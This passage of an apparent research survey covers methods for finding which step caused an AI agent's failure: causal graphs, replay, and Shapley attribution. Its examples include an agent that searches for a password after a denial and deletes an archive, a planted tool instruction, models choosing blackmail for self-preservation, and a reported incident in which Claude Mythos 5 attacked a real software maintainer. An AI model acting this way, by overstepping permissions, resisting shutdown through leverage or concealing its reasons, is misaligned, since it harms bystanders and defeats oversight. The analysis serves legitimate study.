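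If an analyst applied CHIEF to the archive trace and counted the deletion as a failure, steps 2 to 4 would probably form one subtask, freeing disk space. If the checklist allowed the agent to delete only temporary files, CHIEF would flag step 4 and trace the password back to step 3. It would then attribute the failure to step 3 if the checklist also forbade searching for passwords, and to step 4 otherwise. The arrows are the same in both cases, so the result depends on the checklist, which a language model wrote.

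In CHIEF's last stage, which Wang and colleagues call "counterfactual attribution", the method uses the language model to judge what would have happened instead of rerunning the agent. It therefore uses only about 55,000 tokens for each long trace, compared with 432,000 for FAMAS, which reruns the task repeatedly and compares the results.

When the model was given the correct answer to the original task, CHIEF found the decisive step in 52.0% of short traces and 29.3% of long ones. Without that answer, accuracy fell to 45.6% on short traces and stayed the same on long ones.

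### What counts as an edge

Other systems require different evidence for an arrow. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw an arrow from step p to step q only if three conditions hold:

- p comes before q.
- A language model judges that q would not have happened without p.
- The model judges that p would be enough to bring about q.

These conditions should exclude many coincidences, but they can also exclude real causes. Opening the first file was not necessary for the deletion, because a second copy of the password was available. The search was not sufficient either, since it leads to a deletion only if there is a readable password to find.

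DCFA uses the graph to choose a suspect, then examines the steps connected to it. For each one, a language model predicts what the final answer would have been if the agents had done everything correctly through that step. The step's credit is how much closer this answer is to the correct one than the answer predicted without correcting that step.

Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRCA*, start from a user's complaint. In one of their examples, a user asks why the agent used a value of 40 when the configuration specifies 42, and SIRCA looks for the step that introduced the 40. If there is no complaint, it writes one from the available information about the failure. Each ordinary arrow between steps has a weight:

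w = δ · η · κ

Here δ is how much the later step depends on the earlier one, η is how strongly the error carries over, and κ is 1 if text from the trace supports the connection and 0.4 if not. The strength of a path is the geometric mean of its weights, so a path with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 has a strength of √0.4, or about 0.63.

To test a suspected cause, SIRCA deletes its node from the graph and measures how much of the total path strength disappears. It normally looks for repairs that remove at least 80% of that strength and that a language model judges likely to solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues call this a static intervention because it does not rerun the agent. The test relies only on the graph, so an invented arrow affects the result as much as a real one with the same weight.

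*From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents CEG-Agent, which also uses a language model but distinguishes more kinds of node. An anomaly is something odd that did not contribute to the failure, such as a harmless repeated tool call. An error is something that did contribute, and a failure is the bad outcome itself. Errors can cause or amplify other errors and contribute to failures, while anomalies have no causal arrows. This distinction would help with the archive trace, where an analyst must decide whether the search was a cause of the deletion or merely unusual.

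Two systems use fixed rules to draw arrows. One, *AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026), connects consecutive actions by the same agent, each sent message to its receipt, and steps that produce data to steps that use it. It then works backwards from the visible error and ranks the earlier steps with a formula. The diagnosis needs no language model and takes 0.12 seconds on average.

*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph by connecting each step to the next. It also links steps that share something, such as a record or an error message. Two anomaly detectors then find suspicious parts of the graph, and a language model uses those parts to write a diagnosis for the agent's next attempt.

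These rules are consistent, but they don't establish causation. In AgentTrace, 61% of the arrows link consecutive actions by the same agent, and an action doesn't necessarily depend on the one before it.

### The best scores on Who&When

The table shows each method's best step accuracy across the language models its developers tried. The figures for FAMAS and random guessing, included for comparison, come from the CHIEF paper.

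| Method | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| CHIEF | 52.0% | 29.3% |
| DCFA | 53.2% | 24.1% |
| SIRCA | 51.6% | 31.0% |
| FAMAS, with reruns | 23.8% | 41.4% |

The best published score appears to be about 53% on short traces. On long traces it is 41% with reruns and 31% without them. The three systems that read the trace score higher than the statistical method of Ma and colleagues, though that method was tested on a much smaller set. Choosing the best language model after seeing the results inflates these scores. Across six models, DCFA averaged 44.8% on short traces and 20.7% on long ones.

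Results for the same method also vary between papers. Jiang and colleagues ran CHIEF under the same settings as SIRCA, which scored 44.4% on short traces. The improvement they report over CHIEF implies that CHIEF scored about 32.5% on short traces, compared with 52.0% in its own paper. On long traces, CHIEF did no better than a language model that read one step at a time without a graph.

Much of SIRCA's advantage comes from choosing between neighbouring steps. When an answer one step away also counts as correct, SIRCA scores 56.9% on short traces, compared with about 54% for a language model that reads the whole trace at once. Separating the origin of an error from its first consequence is useful, but human labels are probably also least reliable for this distinction.

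The graph plays a limited part in SIRCA's Who&When answers. Because the benchmark requires a single step as the answer, Jiang and colleagues added a final stage in which a language model is given the correct answer, reads the trace, and uses the graph only as a hint. Further processing includes a rule that can move blame from a late scrolling step to an earlier search, which may suit web-browsing traces better than others.

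SIRCA did less well on 50 traces from telecommunications work, which had real user complaints and often several root causes. It found at least one correct step in 47.3% of these traces. On average, 19.6% of the steps it named were correct, compared with 23.2% when a language model read the whole trace at once. SIRCA found more of the labelled causes than that simpler method, but also wrongly named more steps.

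### How much the graph contributes

CHIEF's developers tested versions of the system with some parts missing:

| Version of CHIEF | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once, no graph | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| Graph only | 24.6% | 19.0% |
| Graph and checklists | 34.1% | 22.4% |
| Graph and final checks | 27.0% | 22.4% |
| Full system | 52.0% | 29.3% |

The graph by itself added 11 points on short traces and 14 on long ones, but on long traces it lowered the model's accuracy at naming the responsible agent from 50.0% to 37.9%. The graph in this experiment also includes the division into subtasks and the tidy record of each agent's behaviour, and these may have helped more than the arrows. The experiment did not test the checklists and final checks without the graph, nor did it test removing only the arrows that follow the order of events.

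AgentTrace scored 94.9% on 550 artificial failures, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4, but the graph's contribution is again unclear. Features describing a step's position scored 87.3% alone, while features describing its connections scored 34.5%. Adding the connection features to the position features raised accuracy by only about five points. Wang also planted 60% of the errors at the second or third step, in traces of 8 to 15 actions. He argues that early decisions have more influence in deployed systems, but a benchmark that places most errors early can't test this.

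AgentTrace's printed formula also probably can't explain the 87.3% accuracy. It averages four position features, each scaled from 0 to 1: distance from the start of the trace, distance from its end, depth in the graph, and distance to the visible error. The first two always add up to 1. In a simple chain, the last two do too, so every step gets the same score. AgentTrace's graphs have some extra arrows, but probably not enough to produce such high accuracy, so the code may use a different formula.

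The results for AgentTether are more encouraging. Zhao and colleagues gave an agent up to three more attempts at each of 123 customer-service tasks it had failed. AgentTether repaired 85 of them, compared with 53 for retrying without feedback and 55 when the agent wrote its own reflections. One of AgentTether's two detectors had learned from 21,143 successful traces what the graph around a normal step looks like. Without that detector, repairs fell to 57. This is good evidence for the detector, but it doesn't isolate the graph's contribution, because the experiment also removed the detector's training and the other detector still used the graph.

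It is also unclear whether AgentTether repairs more tasks because it locates errors better. In the hardest set of tasks, its main suspect was a median of 5.5 steps from the first required action that the agent got wrong, compared with 6.0 for a simple rule based on recency. Zhao and colleagues point out that the agent may have gone wrong before its first visible violation, which would make this measure too strict.

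In the CEG-Agent paper, Yang and colleagues tested whether causal graphs prepared by other AI systems help an agent on a second attempt. The agent retried 100 failed tasks with each of four hints. It succeeded on 35 with a general suggestion to try again, 40 with a list of the errors that caused the failure, and 38 with a list of only the most important errors. It did best with a description of the failure, which requires no causal graph, succeeding on 42. On web research tasks, the list of causal errors led to 5 successes out of 29, compared with 3 for the description, but Yang and colleagues caution that these samples are too small for firm conclusions.

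### Invented and missing edges

A language model may draw an arrow where there is no influence. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) tests a related ability using small artificial systems whose rules are fully known, so software can calculate exactly which inputs were necessary for an output. In one example, a program for reviewing code lets a change proceed only if it passes its tests and a reviewer approves it. The next day, the program puts the change on hold whatever the inputs are. The failed tests and lack of approval that day therefore did not cause the hold, though they look like an explanation for it.

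DeepSeek R1 correctly simulated 96.0% of the steps in such systems, but it identified the necessary inputs in only 32.1% of the steps where some input mattered. The gap remains for the newer models in a later revision of the study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 82.6% on simulation and 32.8% on identifying necessary inputs, and DeepSeek V3.2 with extended reasoning scored 77.8% and 24.8%. More recent models may do considerably better.

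The most common mistake was including unnecessary causes. It accounted for over 94% of the wrong answers from models without extended reasoning, and 75% to 84% from models with it. A model with the same tendency would draw too many arrows when reading a trace. Training can help. A small Llama model went from 0% to 15.2% after training on a mixture of TempoBench problems and general instructions.

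TempoBench probably makes some arrows look harder to identify than they are. Its systems use abstract signals, while an agent's trace may contain a copied password that makes the connection obvious. TempoBench is a better guide to arrows that depend on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, such as the arrow from the denial to the search.

Different models also produce different graphs from the same traces. In the DCFA study, the average number of arrows for a long trace ranged from 46 with one model to 69 with another. For one failure, the decisive error was at step 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro's graph and at step 12 in GPT-5's. DCFA's second stage, which examines the neighbouring steps, moved Gemini's answer to step 12 as well. This stage corrects only some of the mistakes, raising accuracy by an average of 1.9 points on short traces and 3.5 on long ones.

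Even with a fixed set of categories, models have difficulty reproducing a detailed graph. CEG-Agent scored 51.6 out of 100 on a measure that accepts similar descriptions, and 20.5 on one that requires exact matches. For causal arrows from one error to another, it scored 42.4 on the lenient measure and 2.0 on the exact one. The exact measure counts an arrow only if the system assigns each error to the right event and the right one of eight categories.

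Some influences are hard to find however well a model reads, because a step can mention earlier information without using it. In CHIEF's example, a planning agent noted that a place had to be within a five-minute walk, but the agent that searched the web ignored this requirement. A reader who drew an arrow from every repeated phrase would overestimate how much such instructions influence agents.

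An agent's stated reasoning can also omit an influence. Suppose the disk check in the archive episode had returned a planted instruction to delete old reports. The agent might follow it and write only that the archive was old and large. CHIEF, CEG-Agent and AgentTether all include the agent's stated reasoning in their records, so an incomplete account of its reasons could lead them to the wrong cause.

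A single trace can't show the effect of something that stays the same throughout the episode, such as the prompt. A reader may suspect that a carelessly written prompt makes workarounds more common, but measuring that effect requires a comparison with episodes that use a different prompt.

### Rule-based checks and consensus labels

CHIEF's developers list "hallucinated edges", or connections the model invents, among its limitations, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in a model's judgement can affect SIRCA's results. The most direct safeguard is to require evidence from the trace. SIRCA asks the language model for quotations and uses ordinary software to check that they appear in the right steps. It rejects a complaint record without a valid quotation and gives an unsupported arrow less weight. This catches invented text, but a genuine quotation can still support a false connection.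 For example, the archive was old and large, but that may not be why the agent deleted it.

CEG-Agent's software checks that every error in the graph belongs to a recorded event and has a path to a failure, and that every arrow connects permitted kinds of node. The software repairs simple violations, and a language model reviews problems of meaning. These checks prevent incomplete or contradictory graphs, but requiring every error to lead to a failure could encourage a model to invent an arrow for an error that had no effect.

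Yang and colleagues also used agreement between models to create the reference graphs for their benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted a graph for each of 150 failed traces and revised it after a review by a separate system. Claude and GPT-5.5 then examined and corrected each graph until neither had objections. They reached agreement on 100 traces, and the researchers discarded the other 50. The 100 they kept may be easier to explain than typical failures, and two models can make the same mistake.

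Eight human experts checked the results by preparing their own graphs for all 100 traces. On the lenient measure, the consensus graphs scored 71.5 against the experts' graphs, while CEG-Agent had scored 51.6 against the consensus graphs. This suggests that agreement between models can produce useful labels at much lower cost than human annotation. But the experts, like the models, were reading recorded traces, so their agreement with the models is not evidence that correcting a particular error would have prevented the failure.

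## Rerunning the agent from a changed step

An analyst can often use replay to test whether a different step would have prevented a failure. An agent's run is easier to repeat than a recession or a patient's illness because a complete trace contains the text the model bases its decisions on, and evaluators can run agents in copies of a server or website that they can reset. The analyst makes the change, as with random assignment, and so doesn't need to assume that there are no hidden common causes.

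### What recorded behaviour leaves open

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind made the general case for rerunning agents in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), using agents much simpler than language models. They posed six questions about why a maze-playing agent acts as it does, and argued that observation alone could not answer any of them. Their simulator could rewind an episode, change it and start a new branch.

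In one maze, the type of floor always matched the side where the reward lay. Two agents went to the correct side in about 99% of episodes. When the researchers placed the reward independently of the floor type, one agent still found it 99.6% of the time. The other found it only about half the time, because it had learned to follow the floor type.

Another case is a small example of Markov equivalence. Two agents, blue and red, step left or right at the same moment. One of them leads and the other copies it, except for a random move 10% of the time. The recorded moves fit either agent as the leader equally well, so the probability that blue leads stays at 50% however many moves the analyst collects. The researchers then forced red to go left. If blue goes right, the probability that blue leads rises to 82%, and if blue goes left too, it falls to 36%. A few more forced moves would show which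 agent leads.

Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that observation sometimes reveals part of a causal graph, as when PC finds a collider. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how well observers can predict what an agent will do under new conditions. They assume that the agent has a causal model of its surroundings, that this model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in a familiar environment, and that the agent picks the action with the best expected result.

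In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and an observer knows exactly how often each one works at each level of blood pressure. Two different causal models fit these data perfectly. The patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Working through the two models gives these success rates:

| | Familiar patients | With the second drug, model 1 | With the second drug, model 2 |
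|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

For a patient on the second drug, the AI system will choose treatment 1 if it has learned model 1 and treatment 0 if it has learned model 2. Simulating one such patient would therefore show which model it has learned, which more records of familiar patients cannot do.

Observation can still rule out some actions. In the simplest version of their theorem, with a yes-or-no result and no other information about the situation, the observer can be sure that the agent will not choose action B under the new condition z if there is an action A for which

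P(z and a good result | A) + P(z and a bad result | B) > 1

Both probabilities come from the familiar environment, so z must already have been common there. In the medical example, the sum is 0.6 for one choice of A and B and 0.2 for the other, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Language-model agents don't reliably choose the best action, so the theorem doesn't apply to them exactly. It's still a reason to be cautious about predicting an agent's response to a condition that rarely occurs in the records.

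### Five ways to change a step

Causal Agent Replay (CAR) applies the idea to language-model agents. Shah defines five interventions on a trace. In the archive episode they could work like this:

| Intervention | Change | Archive example |
|---|---|---|
| do_resample | The same model draws its action again from the same state | Ask the model again what to do at step 4 |
| do_action | The analyst forces an action | The agent asks for permission at step 3 instead of searching |
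| do_observation | The analyst replaces a tool result | The search at step 3 finds no password |
| do_context | The analyst edits the history | The history before step 3 no longer contains the denial |
| do_policy | A different model takes over | Another model runs the agent from step 3 |

After any of these changes, the agent makes all its later decisions again. Because the model samples its actions at random, a single rerun is weak evidence. CAR therefore reruns the agent many times from the changed step and reports the share of bad outcomes with a confidence interval.

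The method is based on redrawing, which reruns the agent from a given step and changes only the random sampling. If the agent deletes the archive in half of the reruns from step 4, the outcome was not yet settled at that point. If it deletes the archive in all of them, either the outcome was already settled before step 4 or the agent makes the same choice every time.

### Why an irrelevant early step seems to matter

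Suppose that, after the denial, the agent searches the settings files 60% of the time and otherwise asks for help. If it finds the password, it deletes the archive 50% of the time. The first two steps have no influence on either decision. The recorded episode ended in deletion, so redrawing each step in turn gives:

| Redrawn step | Reruns with a deletion | Change from the recorded episode |
|---|---|---|
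| 1, disk check | 30% | −70 points |
| 2, temporary files | 30% | −70 points |
| 3, search | 30% | −70 points |
| 4, deletion | 50% | −50 points |
| 5, report | 100% | 0 |

The disk check was harmless, but it appears to matter more than the deletion. Redrawing step 1 makes the agent decide again at steps 3 and 4, so the effect measured for step 1 includes the effects of both later decisions, and its size can't identify the cause.

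Shah chooses the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. This commitment step, here step 4, is the last point at which another draw could have made the episode succeed.

The answer depends partly on the number of reruns. If the agent deleted the archive 98% of the time once it had the password, 20 reruns from step 4 would have a 67% chance of all ending in deletion. The rule would then give step 3, but with thousands of reruns it would give step 4. If the agent always used a password it found, the analyst would have to force a different action to expose that decision, because redrawing the action would always produce the same one.

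The rule doesn't use all the information in these reruns. Each row of the table gives the risk just before a step, so subtracting it from the next row's risk shows how much the recorded action raised the risk. The first two steps didn't change it, the search raised it from 30% to 50%, and the deletion raised it from 50% to 100%. This method gives the harmless steps a score of zero and still counts the search's contribution.

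### Dividing responsibility between steps

Some failures happen only if two steps both go wrong. Shah tests this with an artificial three-step model in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps fail. The published total implies that a redrawn step fails 30% of the time. If both are redrawn, the outcome is bad in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of runs, so the two recorded mistakes together account for the other 91 points. Changing one step at a time doesn't recover that total:

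- Redrawing one step while the other keeps its recorded mistake lowers the risk from 100% to 30%. Each step gets 70 points, which adds up to 140.
- Redrawing both steps and then restoring one recorded mistake raises the risk from 9% to 30%. Each step gets 21 points, which adds up to 42.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages over every order in which the analyst could restore the recorded actions:

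φᵢ = average of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of steps restored before step i, and v(S) is the risk when those steps keep their recorded actions and the model redraws the rest. Each of the two steps gets (0.70 + 0.21)/2 = 0.455, and together they get 0.91. CAR estimated 0.44 and 0.45, with roughly zero for the irrelevant third step and a total of 0.909. (The two main figures add up to only 0.89, so rounding and the third step presumably make up the difference.)

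Shapley values are harder to interpret for a real trace. To calculate them for the archive episode, the analyst would sometimes have to redraw step 3 but keep step 4. In the resulting trace, the agent might ask for permission and then delete the archive with a password it had never found.

CAR's accuracy tests all use artificial models with known causes. In one, it found the right step when one of three decisions determined the outcome. These tests are a sensible minimum for any method of this kind, but they don't show how well CAR works on long traces from language models. In the refund example, CAR identifies the refund agent's decision as the cause of the failure, as Shah expected, but no independent answer exists to check this against.

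### Replacing a step with a better one

An analyst can supply a better action instead of having the agent make the same decision again. According to Shah, AgenTracer (2025) replaces actions with correct ones, replays the traces and uses the results to train a model that scores steps.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test to repair failures. A language model is given a step, its context and feedback on the failure, and writes three slightly edited versions of the step. CausalFlow works out what would follow from each version and counts the step as causally responsible if any of them turns failure into success. It keeps the smallest successful edit, and language models then criticise the diagnosis.

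| Benchmark | Failures | Repairs | Test of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 330 | 173 (52.4%) | Predicted outcome |
| MBPP (programming) | 488 | 201 (41.2%) | Actual execution |
| SealQA Hard (web questions) | 146 | 32 (21.9%) | Predicted outcome |
| MedBrowseComp (medical questions) | 335 | 149 (44.5%) | Predicted outcome |

CausalFlow reports 555 repairs for 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. But 354 of those repairs rest on a prediction of what would have happened, so they are closer to the "counterfactual" judgements in CHIEF than to replay. On the programming tasks, where CausalFlow did run the result, a simpler method that asks the model to criticise and rewrite its own answer repaired 80.3% of failures, though with larger edits. The programming totals also contain an error, since 523 successes and 488 failures add up to 1,011, not the 947 tasks listed.

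In mathematics, CausalFlow's repairs only brought accuracy back to the 88.1% that the same model achieved when answering freely. CausalFlow requires the agent to write its steps in a structured format, and accuracy under that format was 75.0% before the repairs.

A successful repair shows that a better step would have been enough to avoid the failure, which is useful for fixing agents, but it is weaker evidence that the original step caused the failure. For example, writing the correct answer into the last line of a calculation would repair almost any arithmetic error, wherever the error began. Bonagiri and colleagues also set the repair rate of a single attempt to zero by definition, so their comparison doesn't show how many failures a second try would have fixed.

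### Reasoning before blackmail

Replay can also start in the middle of a model's reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used it to study a well-known test scenario in which models resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. For each of four models, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail and reran the model 100 times from each sentence.

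Removing a sentence once often doesn't remove its idea, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, fewer than for any other kind of sentence.

The outcomes also barely changed without the self-preservation statements. Macar and colleagues measured the change by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For these statements it was about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, 0.003 would correspond to a shift of about four percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. The researchers conclude that the self-preservation statements are mostly rationalisations, and that the decision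 comes from recognising leverage over someone and planning to use it.

The finding about survival is stronger than the finding about plans. To measure the effect of a sentence, the researchers compared outcomes in reruns where nothing similar appeared later. A rerun that never mentions a plan to blackmail anyone will rarely end in blackmail, so planning sentences would score highly whatever caused the plan. When the researchers measured only the immediate effect of replacing a sentence, all categories of sentence had roughly equal effects. A drive for self-preservation could still influence a model that doesn't write about it.

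Another of their experiments shows that kind of hidden influence. A model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and the researchers selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the opening sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. In a case like this, no single step caused the outcome, so searching for one won't work.

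### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

The most serious incident that investigators have studied by replay happened at UK AISI in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. The model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so one possible explanation was that it lacked evidence that they were real.

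Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by changing what the model knew. They started from a summary of the episode made just before the model submitted the code, like the summaries agent software writes when the history becomes too long. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet connection was live. The model then continued the task from the edited summary, with software simulating the tool results, so these reruns were not exact replays.

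| Information in the summary | Runs in which the attack continued |
|---|---|
| 16 clarifications | 25 of 25 |
| 16 clarifications and a section headed DO NOT ATTACK | 3 of 25 |

The clarifications didn't change the attack rate, but they did change the model's answers to direct questions. With about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. So a simple lack of evidence doesn't explain the attack, and neither does the word "persona" in the original summary. An explicit prohibition greatly reduced the attack rate but didn't stop every attack.

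The role of the model's beliefs is less clear from the reruns. During the attack, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its target was simulated, even when this contradicted the summary. The experiment changed the evidence, not the conclusion the model drew from it, so that conclusion may still have contributed. The reruns also began after the attack was under way, so they show what could have stopped it at that point but not why the agent chose to target the maintainer.

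### Cost, side effects and artificial situations

Replaying long traces takes a lot of computation. Running forward 20 times from each step of a 200-step trace takes 4,000 reruns, or about as much computation as 2,000 full episodes. A Shapley estimate takes far more, because it averages over many orders of restoring the steps, and each order needs about 4,000 reruns. CAR also reruns a combination of steps every time that combination comes up, because reusing an earlier result would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

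Tools with lasting effects are another obstacle, because an agent that sent a payment or an email in the original episode would send it again in every rerun. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools for this reason, and tools with real side effects are outside the scope of CAR. Järviniemi and colleagues had a language model imitate the internet, which is safe but can produce results that a real server would not.

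Model servers also add some randomness. Even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove chance from the model's choices, the output can vary with the number of requests the server handles together. CAR reports how often a replay reproduces the recorded action instead of assuming it will. Shah found that a model on a local machine with a fixed random seed replayed exactly.

This variation matters little when comparing averages, but it limits what an analyst can learn from replay about a single episode. Déletang and colleagues could fix the random seed, so their two branches differed only in the change they had made. Without a fixed seed, an analyst can learn how often the agent would have deleted the archive if there had been no denial, but cannot tell whether it would have done so in this episode. Dawid and Musio's range for the probability of causation therefore still applies, though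 the reruns now share everything up to the changed step.

An edit can also create a situation that the agent would never reach by itself. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options into reasoning about blackmail. Sentences written by hand or copied from other reasoning had little effect on the outcome. They often read as out of place, and the model ignored or soon overwrote them. When the model generated the new sentence at that point, blackmail fell much further, in some cases to zero. A small effect from a handwritten edit is therefore poor evidence that the idea in it doesn't matter. The same doubt applies to the Mythos 5 clarifications, although the model's answers to direct questions suggest that it had processed them.

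Models may also behave differently if they notice that the setting is artificial. In a related set of simulated tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the incident. Such a model might attack more readily because it thinks nobody can get hurt, while a model that suspects its alignment is being tested might behave better than usual. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in the replays, but it also reasoned more often than earlier Anthropic models that it might be in such a test.

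Comparing two groups of reruns in the same simulator removes some of this problem, because both groups use the same artificial tools. It doesn't help if the change itself looks like part of a test, as a section headed DO NOT ATTACK might. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the related simulations, which makes suspicion of a test a less likely explanation, but when asked afterwards it recognised the purpose in 45% of them.

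### Choosing what to rerun

Recorded traces can help choose which steps to rerun from, which reduces the number of runs needed. If a causal graph or a careful reading narrows a 200-step trace to five candidates, rerunning the agent 20 times from each takes 100 runs, instead of the 4,000 needed to cover every step. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a system for teams of agents, DoVer, which forms hypotheses from the log and then tests them by intervention. The shortlist should contain several steps, because methods that use only the trace often miss the labelled step.

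Traces also make it practical to study rare events. An agent that takes an unsafe action once in 1,000 episodes will produce about one example in 1,000 fresh runs. The same number of reruns from just before a recorded unsafe action might produce hundreds.

A table of many episodes can add candidate causes that stay constant within a trace, such as the prompt. It can also show how widely a result applies. Reruns of the archive episode might establish that the denial led to the search on that server, but only other episodes can show whether denials usually have that effect.

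Sometimes nobody can rerun the agent, because it belongs to another company or acted in the real world. Déletang and colleagues asked what an unknown agent that took a red reward after the right-hand gate opened would have done if the left-hand gate had opened instead. They trained two reference agents, one that prefers red rewards and one that prefers green, and used their behaviour to estimate a 99.2% chance that the unknown agent would still have taken the red reward. No experiment on the unknown agent can confirm that estimate, which is reliable only if the agent resembles one of the reference agents.

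## Does the order of steps show what caused what?

When nobody can rerun an agent, the order of the steps is often the best evidence in the record of what caused what. A later event can't cause an earlier one, so the order rules out many causal graphs. But an earlier event may have no effect on a later one, and the order in a log can differ from the order in which the agent learned things or made decisions.

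### What order rules out

Suppose that an agent meets a denial early in an episode with probability 0.2. It then escalates, meaning that it tries to get permissions nobody gave it, with probability 0.3 whether or not there was an early denial. Escalation attempts often fail, so a later denial has probability 0.8 after an escalation and 0.1 otherwise. A static table with one column for any denial and one for any escalation would give these average counts for 1,000 episodes:

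| | Escalation | No escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 252 | 196 |
| No denial | 48 | 504 |

Escalation appears in 56% of the episodes with a denial and 9% of those without one. A company might conclude that denials cause its agents to escalate, and so might loosen their permissions.

In the sequence, however, early denials are not associated with escalation. Agents escalated in 30% of episodes both with an early denial (60 of 200) and without one (240 of 800). In 192 of the 252 episodes with both events, the only denial came after the escalation. Preventing early denials would therefore leave the number of escalations unchanged. A table with separate columns for early and late denials would show the same result, but only because those columns record some of the order.

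Knowing the order of some events can also settle the direction of arrows between events whose order is unknown. *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (2024) gives the example of A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C, which are equivalent. If A came first, only the first graph is possible, even if nobody knows whether B came before C.

*Do we become wiser with time?* (Bang and Didelez, 2023) gives a larger example, with seven variables in three successive periods. Independence tests orient only two of the seven connections. The order of the periods orients two more, which run from one period to the next. These orientations determine another two, because the opposite directions would create colliders that the tests would have detected. The last connection joins two variables in the same period and stays unoriented.

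Order also unrolls loops, as it did for denials and searches, so the analyst can keep the arrows in both directions.

However, as Bang and Didelez point out, order can be evidence that one step didn't cause another, but never that it did. In the 1,000 episodes, order alone shows that denials that came after an escalation didn't cause it, but the analyst had to compare escalation rates to learn that the earlier denials didn't either. According to *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025), knowing the order doesn't add or remove connections in the graph, but it does give them a direction, even when they come from a hidden common cause.

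### When a common cause comes first

Suppose that half the tasks are hard, and that the probabilities of an early denial and a later escalation depend only on difficulty:

| | Early denial | Later escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Easy task | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Of 1,000 episodes, 400 have an early denial. Agents escalate in 160 of those (40%) and in 140 of the other 600 (23%). The denial always comes before the escalation and helps predict it, but has no effect on it. Three quarters of the denials occur on hard tasks, where agents escalate more often whether or not they are denied.

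More episodes would only make the false effect look more certain. As with the badly configured servers, the false effect disappears if the analyst compares tasks of the same difficulty or the evaluator assigns denials at random. Ma and colleagues list task complexity among the common causes that an analyst can observe in multi-agent systems. Changes in the performance of outside services are also common causes, but they usually go unrecorded.

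A similar pattern may exist in records of programming agents. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 traces from SWE-agent, run with four language models and eight versions of its instructions. The plan in the standard instructions is to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and check the patch. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Its failed traces matched the plan slightly better than its successful ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. Removing the reproduction test from the plan lowered GPT-5 mini's success rate, but an analyst who ignored difficulty might suspect from the original traces that the tests were causing the failures.

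### Plans made early and carried out late

A plan can be a common cause too. Suppose an agent decides at step 1 to delete an archive, turns off the server's activity log at step 2 and deletes the archive at step 4. Turning off the log comes before the deletion and predicts it, but the intention to delete caused both. A denial at step 3 would also come before the deletion without having caused it.

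If the agent writes its plan down before acting, the analyst can include the plan as a variable at the step where it appears. This restores the inference only if the written plan covers everything the agent intends.

Agents often depart from the plans they write. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), three models each wrote a plan and then worked through the task one step at a time, with nothing to enforce the plan. On three of four benchmarks, the agents carried out all the checkable steps in the planned order in only 12% to 45% of traces. (The paper's summary gives 22% to 45%, which leaves out the lowest result.) On the fourth, they did so in 42% to 68%. Agents followed longer plans less often. On the web-browsing benchmark Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 73% of its shortest plans but only 6% of those with more than ten steps. However, a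 single missing step counts as a failure, so a plan that fails this test may still have shaped most of the episode.

Experiments by Liu and colleagues show that a plan can matter even when an agent doesn't follow it closely. DeepSeek-R1 complied least with the standard plan, but its success rate fell substantially when they removed it. Agents may also follow plans that nobody wrote down. Without any plan in its instructions, Devstral-small mostly found the code, wrote a test, patched the code and checked the patch, probably because it had learned this workflow in training. When the instructions put the patch before the test, it still tended to write the test first. The most reliable way to measure a plan's effect is therefore to change the plan while keeping the tasks the same, as this study did.

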